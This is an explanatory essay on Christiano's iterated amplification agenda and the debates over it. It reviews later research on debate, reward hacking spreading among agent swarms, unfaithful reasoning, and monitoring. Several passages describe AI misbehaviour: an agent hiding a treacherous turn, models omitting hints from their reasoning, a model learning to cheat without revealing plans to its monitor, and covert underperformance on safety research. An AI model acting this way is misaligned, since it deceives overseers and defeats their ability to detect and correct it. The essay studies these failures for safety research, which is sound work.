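Christiano replied that the trainers choose which tasks go into the average. About half would be repeats of one task, looking for an input that makes the current agent behave badly. A team that kept failing at this would have a poor average. A team that fails 10% of the time can still expose the fault in the other nine tests out of ten. Christiano hoped that this would let a team that is only good on average provide a worst-case guarantee about the agent it tests. He added that "we are just screwed anyway" if no team can learn to do this.

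Wei Dai asked how it helps to know that most versions of the agent are safe, since the agent changes throughout training. Christiano proposed freezing a version that seems safe and testing it for much longer.

Repeated tests help less if the team keeps making the same mistake. Christiano hoped to limit this with results from online learning, the study of programs that keep learning from a stream of cases without assuming that tomorrow's cases will resemble today's. These results limit a program's regret, which Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control* defines as the gap between its performance and that of the best predictor in some class. A standard example is a gambler with d slot machines who sees only the payout of the machine he plays. After T plays, a good strategy keeps his total regret, compared with always playing the best machine, to at most

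2√(d · log d · T)

Dividing by T gives the average regret per play. With ten machines and payouts between 0 and 1, this average is at most about 0.096 after 10,000 plays and about 0.0096 after 1,000,000, so playing a hundred times as much lowers the bound by a factor of ten.

Wei Dai asked what d would stand for in Christiano's plan. If it was the number of models that training could produce, both d and the amount of practice required would be astronomically large. Christiano replied that the two d's in the formula stand for different quantities. The one inside the logarithm is the number of possible models, and taking the logarithm makes even an enormous number manageable. The other reflects how many things the learner has to try at random before it gets a useful signal. In a made-up example with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible models but only ten options to explore, about 2.8 million steps bring the average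 regret below 0.1. Christiano hoped to keep exploration easy by having the team demonstrate good actions for the new agent to imitate. He also thought researchers could check by experiment whether this was working, and he didn't expect his approach to fail here.

Low regret does not show that the best available model is good. If training cannot produce a model that spots a dangerous agent, the team can match the best available model and still miss the danger. Christiano accepted that he would have to argue separately that the task is "not too hard".

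A limit on total regret also permits long runs of mistakes. Over a million plays with ten machines, the formula allows a total regret of about 9,600. Wei Dai observed that if a system was still 1,000 short of its limit, it could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without breaking the guarantee. Christiano replied that one could ask 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny part of the cost of training.

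That doesn't help once training is over. Christiano acknowledged that a system people train for a while and then deploy could perform arbitrarily badly until they correct it, and after a catastrophe they generally can't. Wei Dai thought the human part of the plan was especially vulnerable because, if the world changes and the agents that learned from people need new guidance, people may be far too slow to give it. Developers would then have to either fall behind their competitors or carry on without enough human feedback.

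Christiano agreed that this could happen. He noted that every machine learning system needs new data when conditions change, although an unaligned one can get it from the world. He hoped to break questions down until people only had to answer very simple ones, whose answers would hold in almost any circumstances. He put the chance of reducing the human's part to small queries, or removing it altogether, at 50% or more, assuming that iterated amplification works at all. Where that wasn't possible, he suggested training on likely situations and keeping the human tasks fairly abstract.

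### Zhu's own doubt

Zhu had presented corrigibility in the FAQ as self-reinforcing. In the comments, he said he suspected that training would more easily produce agents that seem corrigible until they can carry out a treacherous turn, behaving well under supervision and then turning on their operators once it is safe. He imagined an agent that spends 99% of its thinking doing exactly what a corrigible agent would do, and 1% working out whether its trainers are still testing it. He argued that an agent could hide that 1% in so many ways that the overseer would need to understand its thinking completely to find it, and that no existing technique came close to providing such an understanding.

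Christiano recognised this as the standard threat and disagreed about the need for complete understanding. He had three hopes.

Adversarial training means searching for situations that would make the agent betray its operators, and then training it not to. The search has to be much better than random testing. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent betrays its operators in one situation in a billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding one, but an agent that then faced ten billion situations would almost certainly meet one. Christiano therefore wanted to give the testers advantages they wouldn't have in real life. For example, they might set the network's internal activity directly, or only have to find a case where the agent thinks anything remotely suspicious.

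Verification would check the agent's behaviour on whole ranges of inputs at once, whereas ordinary testing tries inputs one by one. Christiano described verification only vaguely.

Interpretability means looking inside the network for the part that computes whether it is time for a treacherous turn. Gradient descent keeps what improves behaviour in training, so Christiano expected any such part to be closely connected to parts that are useful, which would make it easier to find.

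Zhu was still confused about how these methods would stop the well-hidden 1% from arising. He asked whether gradient descent would favour an agent that put all its effort into the job. Christiano didn't think that was enough to make bad behaviour unlikely. He relied instead on the overseer having a very good chance of noticing if a model is thinking something catastrophically dangerous. How good that chance needs to be depends on how readily training produces such models, which neither of them could say.

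### Where the comments correct the FAQ

Zhu didn't see how the plan could work if the overseer only inspected an agent's justifications and something like its inner monologue. Christiano told him to imagine the overseer inspecting what the agent does, and also probing what it would do in hypothetical situations. Looking inside the agent helps the overseer judge that behaviour and think of situations to try. This might not involve explicit inspection, because the overseer could share part of the agent's network and draw on the same internal information. An agent that explained itself convincingly but falsely could still reveal its intentions by what it does when given a staged opportunity to seize control. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* mentions red teams that invent such situations in only one clause but spends several answers on explanations, so anyone who reads only the FAQ could easily picture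 the overseer as an examiner who questions the agent about its reasons and punishes suspicious answers.

The analogy to a tax evader who is too frightened to cheat is also misleading. Harsh penalties might deter an agent that would otherwise betray its operators, but Christiano wants trainers to find and remove that tendency before the agent acts on it. By his definition, a catastrophic failure is unrecoverable even if it happens in the lab, so there may be no one left to impose the penalty.

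Christiano's image of the ravine also covers less than the FAQ suggests. The ravine is meant to stop slightly imperfect agents from gradually getting worse. Christiano told Zhu that an agent waiting for a treacherous turn was never in the ravine. Trainers need adversarial training, verification or interpretability to catch such an agent.

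## How the FAQ spread the agenda and what later tests found

Rohin Shah recommended the FAQ in the highlights of his weekly Alignment Newsletter the day after Zhu posted it. He didn't summarize it because it was long and covered so much. One reader later commented on the post that they had felt they understood the agenda as a whole for the first time. They thought the FAQ was a major reason they eventually came to work on the agenda.

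About a year after 2018 ended, LessWrong users voted on that year's best posts in the *2018 Review*. The FAQ came seventh among the 20 posts about AI, but only 59 of the 430 eligible voters took part, and the median post got 17 votes. The organisers estimated that two or three people casting moderately strong votes could move a post about ten places in the full list of 75. The result shows that a small group of regulars valued the FAQ, but it is too noisy to show that they preferred it to the posts ranked just below.

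In *10 posts I like in the 2018 Review* (2020), Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, picked the FAQ together with Yudkowsky's earlier critique of Christiano. He wrote that the two were perhaps the first time he had really understood Christiano's ideas. He valued the FAQ mostly because he saw Zhu's explanatory work as a necessary step in keeping the exchanges between Yudkowsky and Christiano going.

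Two long guides followed in 2020, Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* in August and Rafael Harth's *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* in November. Both link to the FAQ, but we can't tell from the links how much either writer learned from it. Both thought another explanation was worth writing, which suggests that many people were still confused. LessWrong also began republishing Christiano's own essays as a series in autumn 2018, so the FAQ's effect is hard to separate from theirs. The best evidence that the FAQ changed what anyone worked on is that single comment from a reader.

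### Splitting up hard tasks

Zhu thought people could break down many tasks that seem indivisible. Someone stuck on a maths problem can list possible approaches and try each one. To make the list, they can look at particular features of the problem and ask whether they have solved anything similar. To explain how an AI would learn to do this, Zhu pointed to Ought, a nonprofit that was collecting data on how people split up tasks.

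Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published the first experiment with the training loop itself in October 2018, as *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They chose five problems that a short program can solve, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and trained a neural network on them without giving it the correct answers to the full problems. In one of the five, the network had to say where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle of 64 items up to 64 times. If σ is the shuffle and x is the item's starting position, then

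σ⁶⁴(x) = σ³²(σ³²(x))

The network could therefore answer a question about 64 shuffles by answering two about 32. After six halvings, the question was about a single shuffle, which the network could look up. As it became reliable on short sequences, its answers to those provided the training signal for longer ones. On all five problems it did about as well as a network trained directly on correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown.

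So the loop can work if someone supplies a sound way to split the problem and every piece has a definite answer. But a program did the splitting here, and real overseers would have to split tasks that nobody knows how to program.

OpenAI tried something closer to that with novels. In *Recursively summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge each step from the text that went into it, so they didn't have to read the book to train the model. For the final test, people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries out of 7. Roughly 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, about the average for a summary written by a person, and roughly 15% scored 5.

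Many of the summaries read like lists of events. Splitting a novel makes this hard to avoid, because whoever summarizes chapter two can't know that a minor detail will matter in chapter thirty. Later models could take in a whole novel at once, which removed the main practical reason for splitting it.

Ought ran its tests on people. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an experiment with short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument. The group could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, because the arguments for false claims tended to contain an implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. Ought later built Elicit, an AI research assistant.

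A more modest version of the idea, in which one assistant helps one person judge, has done better. William Saunders, who had earlier proposed the penalty rule for audits, tested it with colleagues at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they read a model's critiques. However, the models seemed able to detect some flaws that they left out of their critiques, so an overseer who relies on the critiques may not learn of them.

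By late 2026, teams of AI agents routinely split up large programming and mathematical jobs. They do best where a test suite or proof checker can check each finished piece. Christiano's plan needs the splitting to work on questions that can't be checked this way, and there is much less evidence that it does.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The clearest theoretical obstacle came from work on debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and others at OpenAI proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue before a human judge, and each tries to expose flaws in the other's case. Like Christiano's teams, they break a hard claim into smaller ones until a person can judge what is left.

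Beth Barnes described the obstacle in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), after she and others at OpenAI had people debate physics questions. A dishonest debater can present a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say which step is wrong. Questioning the dishonest debater doesn't help, because they don't know which step is wrong either.

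Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of them is false, and all of them look equally plausible. An honest debater who has to pick one step to attack has a 0.1% chance of picking the false one. The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody finds a mistake, since that would also reject the sound ones.

This casts doubt on the FAQ's argument that a team of assistants would catch a subversive plan because the team is stronger than the agent that made the plan. Being stronger may not be enough if a misleading argument takes far less work to produce than to check.

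Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a way around the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without finding the false one. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that smaller claim.

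In the 1,000-step example, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99.9%. If it treats the steps as independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion's probability is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The estimator has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it has no obvious estimate to dispute.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computing power as its opponent, as long as the argument is stable. Roughly, an argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its steps can't change the conclusion much. The 1,000-step argument is very unstable, because lowering each step from 100% to 99.9% takes the conclusion from certain to less likely than not. An honest prover whose only argument for a true claim looked like this could lose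 too, so the method blocks some true arguments as well as false ones. How serious this problem is depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which the proof doesn't establish.

### When agents learn to cheat from each other

Christiano's plan also depends on a team of trustworthy agents being trustworthy as a whole. Zhu listed this as an open problem, and one proposed remedy was to have several agents do the same job and vote.

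Sumer Vaid tested how AI agents influence each other in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026). Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by cheating on it. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

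These results weaken the case for voting. Suppose each of five agents has a 1% chance of cheating on its own. If they act independently, the chance that at least three cheat is about 0.001%. If instead the others see any cheating and see it accepted, and each has a 94% chance of copying it, the chance of a cheating majority rises to about 4.9%, nearly 5,000 times higher. Only the 94% comes from Vaid, and a real team might behave differently. Christiano's suggestion that three agents talk before they vote would give cheating a chance to spread, as would the shared memory in the strong version of HCH. Keeping the agents apart until they have voted should help, but then they can't build on each other's work.

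Vaid's agents were ordinary frontier models that had not gone through the plan's repeated rounds of audits, so they were not corrigible in Christiano's sense. A corrigible agent that saw a teammate cheat should report it, or at least ask the overseer whether cheating was acceptable. The experiments therefore don't refute the claim that corrigible agents would stay corrigible in a team. But they show that an agent's good behaviour when working alone is poor evidence of how it will behave in a team, so trainers who want corrigible teams would have to test whole teams.

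### Honest explanations

The FAQ's audits depend on honesty being the easiest way for an agent to earn its reward.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. The researchers gave them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

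In another part of the study, the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of the questions. In five of the six settings, they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Unlike Zhu's meticulous boss, the trainers in these experiments rewarded answers without questioning the models about their reasons. The experiments therefore didn't test whether thorough questioning would have produced honesty, but they do show that training on results doesn't automatically make models honest.

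Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to Zhu's proposal in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model as it worked on programming tasks. The stronger model often wrote down its plans to cheat. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. The researchers then penalised the stronger model whenever GPT-4o flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated a good deal but no longer wrote down its plans to do so.

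The FAQ's argument about penalties assumes that the overseer controls the chance of detection. In this experiment, training against the monitor lowered that chance, because it favoured cheating that the monitor couldn't detect. The monitor was weaker than the model it watched, whereas Christiano's overseer is meant to be stronger than the model. A stronger monitor would probably have caught more. But punishment can still lower the chance of detection whenever the overseer misses some kinds of cheating more often than others. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that a much newer model had quietly done worse work on some safety research and that its monitors had mostly missed it.

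The transparent cognition problem on Zhu's list is how to let an overseer read the network itself, so that the overseer doesn't have to rely on what the network says. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) describes Anthropic's progress on it. The team is moving away from trying to explain neural networks fully, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. It has had more success translating a network's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on models in use. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

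That is real progress on a problem that was almost entirely open when Zhu wrote the FAQ. It also supports Christiano's hope that an overseer could learn something useful from a network's internals without understanding all of them. But the FAQ relied mainly on audits to keep agents honest, and Anthropic's tools can't yet be relied on that heavily.

### Why Christiano's work moved on

Christiano ended up running the language model alignment team at OpenAI. By 2021, when Filan interviewed him, he had left and was working at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded. He still aimed to align AI, and he guessed that the risk of failing at this made humanity's future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

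He compared failure to the situation of a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and finds that nothing ever quite happens, rather than to a sudden revolt. The person can't find out what is going on or whom to hold accountable. Similarly, the AI systems know things that the people in charge don't know and have no way to find out.

Christiano had set out this problem in his essay *Inaccessible Information* (2020). Trainers can check a model's prediction of what Alice will say next by waiting for her to speak. The model may predict her words by representing what she is thinking, but nobody can check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?" in the same way. Training rewards answers that look right to whoever is checking, and these may differ from what the model represents internally.

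*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, works through an example in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A thief might take the diamond and fool the camera, and the AI might know. The owners train the AI to answer "Is the diamond still there?" using cases where they are sure of the answer. The AI could get all of these cases right either by reporting what it knows or by reporting what a person watching the camera would believe. The two methods give different answers only when the person is wrong, which is when the owners most need the truth.

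A team of assistants, as in iterated amplification, would help the owners understand more. But Christiano and his co-authors wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and they could imagine an AI learning ideas in training that the owners and their assistants couldn't work out themselves, at least not at a competitive cost. Wei Dai had raised this difficulty about translation, and here it applies to everything a network learns. A team that can't find out what the agent knows may be stronger in other ways and still not be a reliable judge.

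Christiano remained more hopeful than most of his colleagues. In 2021 he put the odds at about 50–50 that someone could develop an algorithm for aligning powerful machine learning systems that looks on paper as if it should just work. By 2023, when he was head of the Alignment Research Center, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was looking for a precise definition of what it means to explain a network's behaviour. A program could use such an explanation to detect when the network does something for a different reason than it did in training, such as reporting that a diamond is safe when the camera feed has been faked. No person would have to understand the explanation, and the network would not have to provide it.
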